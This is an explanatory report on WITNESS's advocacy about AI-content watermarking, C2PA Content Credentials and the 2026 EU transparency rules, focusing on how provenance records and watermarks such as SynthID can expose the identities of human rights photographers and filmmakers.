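# WITNESS on watermarking, AI disclosure and the privacy of creators

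## What WITNESS is and how AI content is marked

AI disclosure means telling an audience that software generated or altered what they see, hear or read. Companies and lawmakers rely on a few methods, such as signals hidden in the content, signed records attached to the file and icons on the screen. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, supports all of these but holds that no single one is enough, and that none should force the people who make images and recordings to identify themselves.

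WITNESS came to AI disclosure and watermarking through its work with video. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, WITNESS (2024) said it helps people "use video and technology to protect and defend their rights". Much of that video shows abuses, and the people who film it need others to believe them. WITNESS (2022) wrote that the lives of activists and civic journalists in conflict zones often depend on the integrity of the images they share. Perpetrators have long dismissed incriminating footage as fake, according to *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI* (Gregory and Vazquez Llorente, 2023), and convincing synthetic video makes that excuse easier to accept. Scholars call this the "liar's dividend", the advantage guilty people gain in denying real evidence once the public knows that anything could be fake.

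People who film abuses need others to be able to verify their footage, but they also need to stay safe. The more a record contains about where, when and by whom a video was shot, the easier it is to verify the video and to find the person who shot it. In *Why watermarking AI-generated content won't guarantee trust online* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidelines with technology companies and civil society, credited WITNESS with raising this risk. Her example was a human rights defender whose photographs of abuses carry identifying information in a watermark, which makes the photographer an easy target for an authoritarian government. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a photographer wants to show that a picture comes through a known news agency while staying anonymous. The agency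 itself prefers not to know who took the picture, because a court or government could then compel it to identify the photographer.

### From ProofMode to the US Senate

Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, trace WITNESS's technical work on this problem to 2012, when it began collaborating with the Guardian Project, a group of privacy-minded software developers, on tools like ProofMode, an app that helps people capture and verify digital evidence. In 2018 WITNESS started "Prepare, Don't Panic", a programme of research and consultation on deepfakes, and later held workshops in Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia. Its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* described a risk in verification work like its own: if a tick becomes the normal sign of a genuine video, people who cannot or dare not obtain one may lose their credibility. In 2021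 WITNESS joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) at its start. Technology and media companies formed the coalition to write a common standard for provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what was done to it.

*The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Gregory, 2023) is the fullest early statement of WITNESS's position. Sam Gregory, the organization's executive director, gave it as written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that July to disclose AI-generated content, and watermarking was the favored solution at the time. Gregory argued that consumers could not be expected to spot fakes by eye and that regulators could not manage the risks alone. He added, "Single technical solutions will not be sufficient either." He expected any workable scheme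 to combine signed provenance records, covering AI-made, ordinary and mixed media, with watermarks or similar signals that specifically confirm the use of AI. Detection software would have to deal with content that carried neither.

He said the public needs to know how AI contributed to a picture, but that this "should not require a correlation to the identity of 'who' made the content". He asked Congress to prohibit schemes from including personal data by default. He also said the law might in certain cases require a notice that AI made something, but that attaching provenance to content made without AI should always be optional. To explain why, he compared a citizen journalist who avoids provenance tools for fear of exposure with a foreign state broadcaster that uses them on everything. If audiences take the credential as a sign of truth, they will trust the broadcaster more and the journalist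 less, whatever either of them reports.

WITNESS has kept to this position, though it has become more confident in mandatory marking. In October 2023 Gregory and Vazquez Llorente, then WITNESS's head of law and policy for technology, warned legislators against a blanket duty to disclose AI content "unless carefully thought through". By January 2026, in comments on draft European rules, WITNESS (2026) welcomed a requirement for AI providers to apply several marks to the same content. The two statements are compatible, since a mark that only machines read does not interrupt a film or a joke. WITNESS's demand that marks and provenance data contain no personally identifiable information "by default" stayed almost word for word the same. The words "by default" leave room for a photographer who wants credit, which WITNESS allows for in its comments. It compares provenance to a recipe, where "sometimes,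 it's about knowing the chef", but the audience mainly wants to know the ingredients and how they were combined.

WITNESS belongs to C2PA and helps to write the standard it criticises, which complicates its role as a critic. The coalition's other members include Microsoft, Adobe, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC. WITNESS helped to write C2PA's guiding principles and argued for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs and where it leads the assessment of how the standard could hurt people. It has continued to raise concerns as a member. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory concede that it is too early to tell whether companies will act on the harms WITNESS has identified when commercial pressure discourages it, and they want an independent body able to recommend penalties for harmful uses of the standard. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which WITNESS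 published in July 2026, discusses how provenance systems without proper safeguards could amplify surveillance. Any bias from membership is more likely to be a preference for signed provenance over other techniques than a reluctance to criticise, since WITNESS has worked on signed provenance for more than a decade.

### Five techniques and one photograph

Loose use of the word "watermarking" has confused much of the public debate. Gregory told the senators that the word served as a catch-all for visible labels, invisible signals and signed metadata, which work and fail in different ways. Fingerprints and after-the-fact detection belong in the same discussion, although neither marks the content.

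Suppose a woman photographs police officers beating a man at a demonstration, and a bystander's face is clearly visible behind them. Before publishing the picture, she uses an AI tool to replace the face with an invented one so that the police cannot track the bystander down. The photograph is now partly synthetic, though the beating it shows is real.

A newspaper that runs the picture can print a label beneath it, such as "Edited with AI", which readers can see without any special tool. But they cannot tell from the label that the AI changed only one face, and some will conclude that the beating never happened. A visible watermark, such as a logo that the editing tool stamps in a corner, has the same shortcoming. Anyone can also crop or mask it, and specialised software can erase it without a trace.

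The tool can instead hide a signal in the picture. An encoder changes pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark of this kind. Because the pattern is in the image itself, it can survive compression, filters and colour changes, and it stays with a copy that has lost all its attached data. But an invisible watermark holds little information. A detector might reveal that a certain company's AI was involved, or recover a short identifier, but the woman's readers would still not know which face she changed.

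Metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture, can hold the whole account. Cameras have long written the date and settings, and often the location, into photographs in a format called Exif, which anyone can alter. Under the C2PA standard, the editing tool writes a more structured record, called a manifest, and digitally signs it to produce a Content Credential. In this case the manifest could list the original photograph as an "ingredient", state that an AI tool edited it, and show which region was edited. But the record can be removed because it is stored alongside the pixels rather than in them. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente note that many social media platforms strip metadata from uploads, often for privacy and security reasons that WITNESS would normally support.

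To fingerprint a picture, the company behind the editing tool computes a short code from the picture's appearance and keeps it in a database, without adding anything to the picture. When a copy turns up elsewhere, an investigator computes the code again and looks for a close match. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, judge fingerprints too weak for high-confidence verdicts and expensive at scale, though useful to forensic specialists. Fingerprinting also puts privacy at risk, because if the company stores the woman's account name next to the code, anyone who obtains both the picture and the database can find her.

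After-the-fact detection needs no cooperation from the company. An analyst runs the photograph through software trained to recognise traces that AI generators leave, and gets an estimate. For unmarked content, there may be little else to go on besides ordinary reporting. Gregory nonetheless called detection flawed, because detectors often fail on generation methods they weren't trained on and the results frequently need an expert to interpret them. In WITNESS's experience, public use of such tools has sometimes increased doubt about real footage. Even a perfect detector could have this effect with the photograph of the beating, because the police could cite a correct report of synthetic pixels as proof that the scene is a fake.

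Engineers can combine these methods so that one still works when another is removed. Young and colleagues favour having the invisible watermark carry an identifier for a stored copy of the manifest. If a platform strips the metadata, a checker reads the watermark, looks up the identifier and recovers the full record. WITNESS similarly argues for what the European drafters call multi-layered marking, because a visible label gives the audience a quick cue and the signed record remains available if someone removes the label.

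### How a hash and a signature reveal tampering

Signed metadata depends on two pieces of mathematics. A hash function H takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is one word or a feature film. If someone changes a single pixel, the result changes beyond recognition, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. (The designers of fingerprints want the reverse, a code that barely moves when the picture barely changes.)

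A digital signature links a message to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes a signature *s* from a message *m* and the private key. Anyone can then test *m* and *s* against the public key, and the test succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly *m*.

C2PA (2025) describes a manifest as having three parts: assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are individual statements, for instance that someone created or edited the picture. The claim gathers the assertions together, and the signature protects the claim and, through it, the assertions. Every manifest must include an assertion called a hard binding, which in the simplest case holds the hash of the picture, so the protection extends to the picture as well.

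Suppose a police press officer retouches the photograph to remove a baton. A checker computes H(retouched picture), compares it with the hash in the manifest, and finds that they differ. If the officer overwrites the stored hash with the new one, the signature test fails because the signed material has changed. The officer can't sign again in the original signer's name without that signer's private key. The officer can still delete the manifest, but then the checker finds no record and no evidence of tampering. If the officer also signs the retouched picture with another key, the test succeeds but shows a different signer. C2PA deals with such substitutes through certificates, in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of a key, and a public list of the authorities it trusts.

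These checks establish that a record is intact and who signed it, but the signer can still lie. C2PA's technical working group acknowledges this, writing that Content Credentials do not establish whether provenance data is true and are "not a cure-all for misinformation". The checks also don't require the photographer's name. When an editing tool signs with its manufacturer's key, a checker can confirm every step of the edit without learning who made it. Gregory's separation of "how" from "who" is therefore technically possible, but whether it holds in practice depends on what companies put in the record and what governments demand from them.

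### The European rules of 2026

European Union law now requires AI content to be marked. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, is a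 voluntary route to compliance, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain whom and what the law covers. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. WITNESS took part in both working groups behind the Code. According to a summary of the final text by IPTC (2026), the news industry's body for metadata standards, providers who sign the Code are to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, while fingerprinting and logging are optional.

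## Marking AI content when it is made

In August 2023 Google launched SynthID, the kind of invisible watermark that signatories to the European Code agree to apply. By May 2026 the company had applied it to more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). WITNESS has cited SynthID both as an example of the limits of watermarks and as proof that companies can mark content in several ways at once.

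### How SynthID marks images and text

For images, Google trains two neural networks as a pair, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explain in *SynthID-Image* (2025). The encoder *f* takes a finished picture *x* and returns a copy *f(x)* with slightly altered pixels. The decoder *g* takes any picture and judges whether it carries the mark. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

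The first term penalizes missing a mark, and the second penalizes finding one in an unmarked picture. τ is a random alteration, such as a crop, a filter or compression, that damages the picture before it reaches the decoder, so the networks learn a mark that survives ordinary handling. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the copy below a limit ε. A stronger mark would survive more damage, but people would start to notice it.

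The decoder produces a score, and Google needs a rule for when that score is high enough to report a watermark. Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. Suppose Google keeps 9,999 such pictures, and four of them score at least as high as the one under test. The result is (1 + 4)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. If Google tolerates one false alarm in 1,000, it reports a watermark, because 0.0005 is below 0.001. Google can also let the detector abstain in doubtful cases.

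A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Google's SynthID uses a secret key to score the candidate words and makes high-scoring words more likely to be picked. Over a long passage, these words appear more often than chance would explain, and a detector with the key can measure the excess. The watermark cannot influence the choice of words where only one continuation is plausible, as in a memorised quotation. *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (Axios, 2024) reported that Google brought the method to its Gemini models in May 2024. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since announced text watermarks for Claude.

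### What a payload can hold

A yes-or-no watermark shows only that a certain family of AI tools handled the file. An encoder can also write a message into the mark, called a payload, which the decoder reads back as a string of bits. Gowal and colleagues report a 136-bit payload in a 512-by-512-pixel picture for SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies.

A 136-bit payload is far more than a company would need to number every person alive. With *C* bits, an encoder can write 2^C different messages. Thirty-two bits give about 4.3 billion, which is too few, but 33 bits give about 8.6 billion. The payload could hold four 33-bit numbers, with four bits left over.

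The spare bits matter because damage to a picture flips some of the bits in its watermark. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of alteration at random strengths, and the decoder still read 99.59% of SynthID-O's bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly only about 57% of the time. But if a company wrote a 33-bit number three times and took a majority vote on each bit, it would recover the number about 99.8% of the time. These figures are rough because real errors cluster in badly damaged copies, but they suggest that a payload could reliably identify one person among billions.

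Gowal and colleagues describe payloads that distinguish AI models and business customers. They mention numbering individual users only when discussing other researchers' work, and they do not report that Google does this. But a photographer looking at a marked picture cannot tell whether its payload holds a model version or an account number. Even a random number would identify the photographer if the company recorded which account received it. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency*, a post from February 2026, warns that persistent identifiers can be used to identify and profile people.

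### Who can read the mark

Checking a file for SynthID requires access to a matching decoder, which Google controls. When the company introduced a web portal for this in 2025, it invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. The *SynthID Detector onboarding form* asked that applicants be active journalists or verification professionals with a corporate email address. Activists with only a Gmail account did not qualify, and Google directed them to its Gemini app.

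Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The portal recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Apple is due to follow. Simons notes that Gemini could detect only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's checking site could detect only marks from OpenAI's. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative told Simons there was no other way to get access. The portal accepts images, video and audio, but Rijo's list of formats does not include text. Google's terms ban bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

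WITNESS appears not to have commented on the public portal. Opening the portal to the public partly addresses WITNESS's complaint of a "detection equity" gap, in which the people who most need detection tools cannot get them. But a human rights worker who wants to check sensitive footage must upload it to Google from a named account, and a newsroom or archive with thousands of clips cannot automate the checks.

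### WITNESS on SynthID, 2023 to 2026

On 31 July 2023, before SynthID launched, WITNESS (2023) told a working group of the US President's science advisers that watermarks should carry nothing about the creator's identity. It added that people should not trust content merely because it has no watermark, or distrust content because it has one. On 5 September, a week after the launch, WITNESS's submission to the British parliament, *Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), named SynthID in a footnote as the latest example of hidden disclosure. WITNESS called watermarks "signals of trust" there and warned that using them for yes-or-no verdicts on truth could be catastrophic for communities whose footage is in dispute.

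WITNESS made its first real assessment of watermarks on 2 February 2024, in *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments*. It acknowledged that marks like SynthID were "increasingly robust" to cropping, filters and compression. But it objected that one company's detector could not read another's marks, and that the marks gave little detail about edits made after generation. It also doubted they would be much use outside closed systems, because people can modify open models.

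Two years later, WITNESS itself cited SynthID in *Privacy-First Transparency*, along with Adobe's Content Credentials and OpenAI's use of C2PA, as evidence that multi-layered marking is feasible. The paper describes SynthID as combining a watermark with metadata, although SynthID is only the watermark. The underlying point is still sound. Gowal and colleagues also expect companies to use watermarks together with C2PA metadata, and they write that SynthID alone will not solve misinformation or impersonation.

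### Why a watermark alone is not enough

WITNESS's most concrete example of a mark failing involves Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In its January 2026 comments on the European draft, WITNESS pointed out that people had removed the watermarks from Sora videos within days of release. It did not specify what kind of watermark. Visible marks are much easier to remove than invisible ones, so the example alone isn't evidence against SynthID.

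Google's figures suggest that accidental loss is now a small problem for the best invisible marks. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven rival watermarking models on 10,000 photographs, using the same 30 alterations as in the payload test. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on about one unmarked picture in 1,000. When the alterations were at their most severe, SynthID-O's detector found 99.72% of the marks, against 83.37% for the next best model. It found 98.06% when several severe alterations were combined. Google was testing its own product, and the tests cover only the ordinary handling of pictures. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security against deliberate removal impossible, and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. WITNESS's argument that marks get lost by accident has therefore weakened since 2024, but its argument that people can remove them on purpose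 still holds.

Watermarks can also be forged or falsely detected. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery, in which an attacker adds an AI watermark to a picture that never had one, as a main threat alongside removal. Forgery may be worse for WITNESS's partners, because a government could use a forged mark to dismiss genuine footage. False alarms could have the same effect. According to Rijo, Google says people make about a million verification requests a day. If half of those involved unmarked files and the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them, there would be 500 false alarms a day. Google gives no error rate in the portal's documentation, but concedes that false alarms happen in very rare cases.

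Many generators add no SynthID mark, and no improvement in the detector can make up for that. Suppose a fact-checker examines 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-made, and 60% of the AI-made ones carry a readable mark. A perfect detector flags 300. Of the 700 it does not flag, 200 are AI-made, or about 29%. Google warns users that the portal is "not a general AI detector", but people in a hurry may well take the lack of a flag as proof that a picture is real.

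Even a correct result may not show what AI changed in an image. If the woman who photographed the beating had used a tool that applies SynthID to replace the bystander's face, the portal would report a watermark, which Google says means that AI probably generated or edited the file. The portal flags the marked segments of video and audio, but Rijo reports that for images it shows only whether a mark is present. That result would give the police the same excuse as a correct report from detection software. This is WITNESS's strongest reason for wanting more than a watermark, because the problem remains even if the technology works perfectly.

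### Several marks on the same content

WITNESS proposes marking content in several layers, because signed metadata can supply detail that a watermark lacks, and the watermark can remain after the metadata is lost. Under the second European draft, the metadata would also contain an identifier that the watermark or a fingerprint could refer to, so that a checker could connect them. Young and colleagues recommend something similar in the Microsoft study.

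Marks on the same file can also contradict each other. Suppose someone generates a fake photograph with a tool that adds a SynthID watermark, then crops it in software that signs a new manifest. If the manifest records the crop but omits the AI generation, its signature is still valid and the watermark is still intact. A website that reads only the metadata would show no sign of AI, while a watermark detector would flag the image as AI-generated. Extra marks therefore help only if checkers read them together and tell the audience when they disagree, which a rule requiring companies to apply both marks does not ensure.

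Some participants in the drafting objected that multi-layered marking was infeasible or went beyond the law. WITNESS answered the feasibility objection by pointing to products already in use, and invited the drafters to collect specific exceptions where several marks would be impractical or harmful. It also welcomed a provision encouraging smaller companies to build on models that already mark their output, which would spare them much of the work. Its examples are persuasive for images, audio and video from large companies, but less so for plain text, which has nowhere to store metadata. The draft encouraged providers to offer a separate signed certificate for text, but readers would not see it if someone copied only the words.

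Critics argued that the Code could not regulate AI models, because Article 50(2) of the AI Act places the marking duty on providers of AI systems, the products built around models. WITNESS proposed wording that leaves legal responsibility with the system's provider but treats marking inside the model as an "enabling condition" for compliance. It argued that some watermarks work best when developers build them in during training. It also cited Article 50(1), which requires providers to design and develop systems so that people are told they are dealing with a machine. That duty does not concern marking content, so it supports WITNESS only by analogy.

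### Open-weight models

SynthID's success is only weak evidence that watermarking can work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Google's encoder marks an image in a separate step after generation. Gowal and colleagues chose this design partly because it works with any generator and is easy to turn on or off. This is convenient for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the step.

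WITNESS therefore wants developers to train the mark into the model itself, so that everything the model generates is marked. The first European draft contained such a measure and the second dropped it. In April 2026 WITNESS asked the drafters to restore it. Under its proposal, developers would add marking during training, people who fine-tune a model would preserve the marking where technically feasible, and hosting platforms would ensure that the models they distribute either retain marking or have it added. Without the measure, WITNESS argued, commercial systems would carry marks, but private use of open-weight models would carry no obligation, and "motivated disinformation actors" would face no obstacle.

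WITNESS concedes that current techniques do not fully survive aggressive fine-tuning or model merging, but replies that "imperfect friction is still friction". This argument is reasonable for the many people who run a model as they downloaded it, but weaker for the disinformation actors WITNESS has in mind, who have the most reason to modify a model or keep using an older one without marks. In April, WITNESS added nothing on legal scope and referred the drafters to other people's analysis. Because the Code is voluntary, companies could accept the duty even if the Act does not impose it, though some might then decline to sign.

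### Who should run the detectors

In its January comments, WITNESS asked for shared verifiers (tools that read marks from many companies) and wanted them to be decentralised. It argued that people should be able to check a file inside the app where they find it, because a central website puts the burden on them to leave the app. Google's portal is shared but central, so it meets only part of this request.

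Companies object that open detectors help attackers. WITNESS accepts that detectors need protection but holds that security is no reason to limit access. This is clearly right for Content Credentials, since any app can include the signature test without helping anyone forge a signature from the public key. Sharing a SynthID decoder is riskier, because an attacker with a private copy can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer finds the mark. Gowal and colleagues warn that removal becomes particularly easy once a decoder is public, and suggest limiting how often people can query it.

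As a compromise, Google could keep the decoder and let other apps send files to it, within limits. People could then check a video where they found it, but Google would still receive the files and decide who may use the decoder. Gowal and colleagues suggest a more thorough solution for future work: a watermark containing a cryptographic signature that anyone could verify. This would need a larger payload than today's watermarks offer.

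## Keeping the creator's identity out of the record

The operator of a central detector can learn which files people check. Content Credentials can also expose a file's creator, because a manifest can include a name, a location and the software used. WITNESS examined this risk when it led C2PA's assessment of how the standard could harm people, and again in a July 2026 report on surveillance.

### The harm assessment

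C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force adapted its method from Microsoft's harms modelling framework and the human rights assessments of BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. According to C2PA, the task force first listed the standard's purposes, its users and the non-users it would affect. It then asked how each group could be harmed, and rated the harms for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate effect on vulnerable groups. Finally, it proposed remedies, including changes to the standard, advice for companies and political action. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory add that WITNESS held regional consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok, and online discussions.

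The assessment covers 38 potential harms in four groups: denial of important services, infringement of human rights, erosion of social and democratic structures, and physical or emotional harm. C2PA (2024) rates the loss of anonymity as high in both severity and likelihood, giving the example of an activist who accidentally leaves a location in a manifest and becomes a target. The risk that governments might use the standard to force journalists to register their identity is rated high in severity and moderate in likelihood. The danger that audiences will dismiss genuine footage because its source cannot or will not use C2PA tools scores high on all five measures.

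The task force assigned these ratings internally, using expert judgement, with help from C2PA specialists and WITNESS's earlier consultations. Much of its evidence comes from cases involving comparable technologies, such as the use of data from the dating app Grindr to expose activists in countries that criminalise homosexuality. C2PA expects to revise the ratings as companies release more products.

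### A filmmaker's export settings

WITNESS illustrates such harms with stories in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. According to its account of the launch in Geneva, the report contains seven scenarios, and about thirty experts reviewed it. In the same account, WITNESS names three pathways to harm: misuse by regulators, failures of implementation, and "architectural capture", which apparently means exploiting the way the system is built. The technology policy blog Techdirt quotes the report at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

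In one scenario that Techdirt quotes, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, as an identity assertion. The setting to stop this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. Late in production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers organising without official recognition. She exports the clip and sends it anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, with her name still in its Content Credentials.

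The filmmaker has used no AI, and nobody has attacked the software. A different default would have protected her. Existing products already have some of these features. *Verified Video*, an event report from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded group that promotes Content Credentials, describes an Adobe manager's demonstration of the editing program Premiere. Premiere packages the credentials of all source files into the exported video and lets users add their identity. Unlike in the scenario, adding a name is optional. But if a camera or another program had already put the filmmaker's name in a source file, it could reach the export even if she didn't add it in Premiere.

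### A group's software

Software can also identify people without recording their names. In another scenario, a human rights organisation documents war crimes and designs its credentials to protect its field staff, but the footage still contains the signature of the tool that made it. In safer regions, the organisation publishes videos under its own name with the same tool's signature. Outside services index the manifests so that anyone can search them. State officials can then match the footage to the public archive. Because they know the organisation works in the area, they can infer who filmed it.

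The officials' confidence depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the footage given what an observer knows. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 people in the region could have filmed it, including 25 of the organisation's staff. With no other information, the chance that the organisation filmed it is 25 in 20,000, or 0.125%. Now suppose only 40 of the 20,000 use the tool, including all 25 staff. The signature makes the anonymity set 500 times smaller, which reveals log₂ 500, or about 9 bits of information, and raises the chance to 25 in 40, or 62.5%. If 10,000 people used the tool, the signature would reveal only one bit and the chance would be 0.25%. These calculations assume that everyone in the set is equally likely to have filmed the event.

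Credentials are still rare, which makes small anonymity sets more plausible. IPTC's running count, *C2PA content credentials*, shows a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images checked by July 2026, or 0.22%. That is a share of images rather than users, and many websites strip manifests, but for now the mere presence of a credential could help an investigator narrow a search.

WITNESS's other scenarios include a reporter whom a government traces through an "anti-disinformation" law, and a local newsroom whose hidden part in a foreign investigation is exposed. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) describes another, in which someone loses the chance of a role because they verified content that a government disliked. WITNESS constructed all of these scenarios, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and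 Trust in C2PA*, an independent review, cites a similar concern from an election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission. The specialist warned that metadata that can identify a smartphone and its owner could lead to persecution.

### How checking a file can expose the viewer

A viewer's software can check a manifest without contacting anyone if the manifest is inside the file and the software already has the certificates it needs. But if a platform has stripped the manifest, the software may have to fetch a copy from a remote database. It may also ask a server whether the signer's certificate is still valid. Each request can show the server's operator which file the viewer is checking, when, and from what internet address and approximate location. Creators can leave similar traces when their software contacts a time-stamping service. According to the passages in Techdirt, the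 standard does not require companies to disclose these requests or let people refuse them.

In its list of mitigations, C2PA (2024) says that the standard favours storing information inside the file and avoids remote requests during normal playback. This reduces the risk, but not when the manifest is missing from the file. Multi-layered marking is meant for that situation, so it makes remote lookups more common. A platform could fetch each record once and show it to all its users, which would hide individual viewers from the outside server, though not from the platform.

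### What WITNESS asks for

WITNESS set out its most precise safeguards in its April 2026 comments on the second draft of the European Code. It objected that the draft had privacy language for two other marking methods but none for signed metadata, the most widely applicable one. The drafters seemed to be relying on the EU's general data protection law. WITNESS considered this inadequate because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and because countries without such a law might copy the Code. It wanted its usual rule of no personal information by default to cover signed metadata too, with exceptions only for information that was strictly necessary or that the user had chosen to add.

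The draft also required companies to keep existing metadata. WITNESS pointed out that a company that deleted a name to protect someone would therefore breach the Code. It proposed letting companies delete personal information if the person concerned asks, or if the record does not need it.

Redaction offers only partial protection. C2PA allows a tool to issue an updated manifest without, say, the location. But the World Privacy Forum notes that the new manifest must show that a redaction took place, and that users cannot redact the list of actions performed on the file. C2PA also acknowledges that older manifests may remain in a database, and that if the database allows lookups by watermark or fingerprint, someone may find one with the sensitive details intact. Never recording those details is therefore much safer than redacting them later.

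WITNESS mainly proposes dividing the record into two kinds of data. System provenance data describes the tools, models, operations and sequence that produced the content, and WITNESS wants companies to record it and preserve what earlier tools recorded. Personal provenance data links content to individuals, original source files or identifying circumstances, and WITNESS wants it left out unless whoever has the right to decide chooses to include it. The second draft had made the whole provenance chain optional, apparently in part to protect privacy. WITNESS replied that the drafters could protect people without giving up information about the use of AI.

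Someone also has to enforce such rules. C2PA has a conformance programme that certifies products, but Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory warn that a product can comply with the standard and still violate human rights. They propose a body, still a concept in mid-2025, that would be independent of C2PA, of the companies that use the standard and of the authorities that issue certificates. It would have a public charter and members from different parts of the world. Its findings would feed into the conformance programme and could lead to a product losing its certificate, though companies could appeal. The threat of losing a certificate would give the maker of the filmmaker's software a strong reason to change its default, but names already in circulation would remain there. The threat would have less effect on a government that issued its own certificates.

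### C2PA's reply and the case for names

According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA removed statements about "identified humans" from its standard in version 2.0, in January 2024, and its drafters called this a "philosophical change". Since then, the signer of a manifest has had to be software or hardware, and C2PA says its own standard statements cannot contain explicit personal information. C2PA (2025) also describes adoption of the standard as "opt-in", and its guidance recommends that companies obtain creators' consent and show them a preview of the information before signing.

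A month after the change, developers set up a separate Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which wrote a specification for identity assertions that companies can still add to a manifest. In WITNESS's scenario, the filmmaker's software uses this extension. The guidance on consent would have protected her, but it is not binding, and she had little choice about the software because her distributors required it.

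Version 2.0 also made signing harder for small groups. C2PA concedes that organisations wanting to sign their own work face higher barriers, because their tools now need a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. A group that got a certificate for its own software might be that software's only user, and its anonymity set would then have one member.

Many creators want to attach their names. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Proving Identity in Provenance* calls verifiable identity "essential for restoring trust online", and C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* argues that news audiences often need to know who is behind the content. These are good reasons to offer identity assertions, which WITNESS accepts when the creator chooses them, but they do not justify attaching a name by default. Audiences who want to know that a trusted newsroom is behind a picture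 may not need the photographer's name.

### Signatures that hide the signer

The certificates in use today make it hard to identify the newsroom without also identifying the photographer. Even a certificate without a name has its own public key, so anyone can tell when two files have the same signer, and the authority that issued it can recognise the holder. Paquin compares several ways around this. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't link two pictures to the same phone, but the issuer can still recognise every certificate.

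With a newer type of signature called BBS, a news agency signs a credential that lists facts about a photographer. For each picture, the photographer's software derives a fresh proof from this credential that reveals only a chosen fact, such as membership of the agency's network. Neither the public nor even the agency that issued the credential can trace the proof to a particular member.

Paquin's other solution keeps ordinary certificates and hides them afterwards with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In simplified form, for a file with hash *h*, the proof shows that there exist a certificate *c* and a signature *s* such that

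a trusted authority issued *c*, *c* was valid, and *s* is a valid signature on *h* under the public key in *c*.

Viewers learn *h* and that the authority is trusted, but they do not learn *c* or *s*. Paquin has built prototypes of both methods. The current standard does not support BBS, and existing checkers cannot process a manifest anonymised with a zero-knowledge proof.

### When system data identifies people

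WITNESS's distinction between personal information and system provenance data fails in its own scenario. Even an anonymous signature would not protect the human rights organisation if the manifest still named its tool. The tool's name is system provenance data, which WITNESS wants to make mandatory. Its draft redaction exception covers only personal information and "does not extend to other provenance data", so the organisation could not count on having the name removed.

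WITNESS could reply that a rare tool in a conflict zone is one of the "identifying circumstances" in its definition of personal provenance data. But whether a tool identifies anyone depends on how many people nearby use it and on what they have published elsewhere. The software cannot determine this when it signs the file, and the answer may change later, for instance if the organisation opens a public archive. Sorting data by type is a useful first safeguard, but it can't catch ordinary facts that identify someone only when combined.

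The European Code limits the problem somewhat because it covers only AI systems, so footage straight from a camera would fall outside WITNESS's proposed duty. But if the organisation used an AI tool to disguise a witness, the tool's provider would have to record that step and keep any system data already in the file. The woman who replaced the bystander's face at the demonstration would face a similar problem if few people there used her editing tool.

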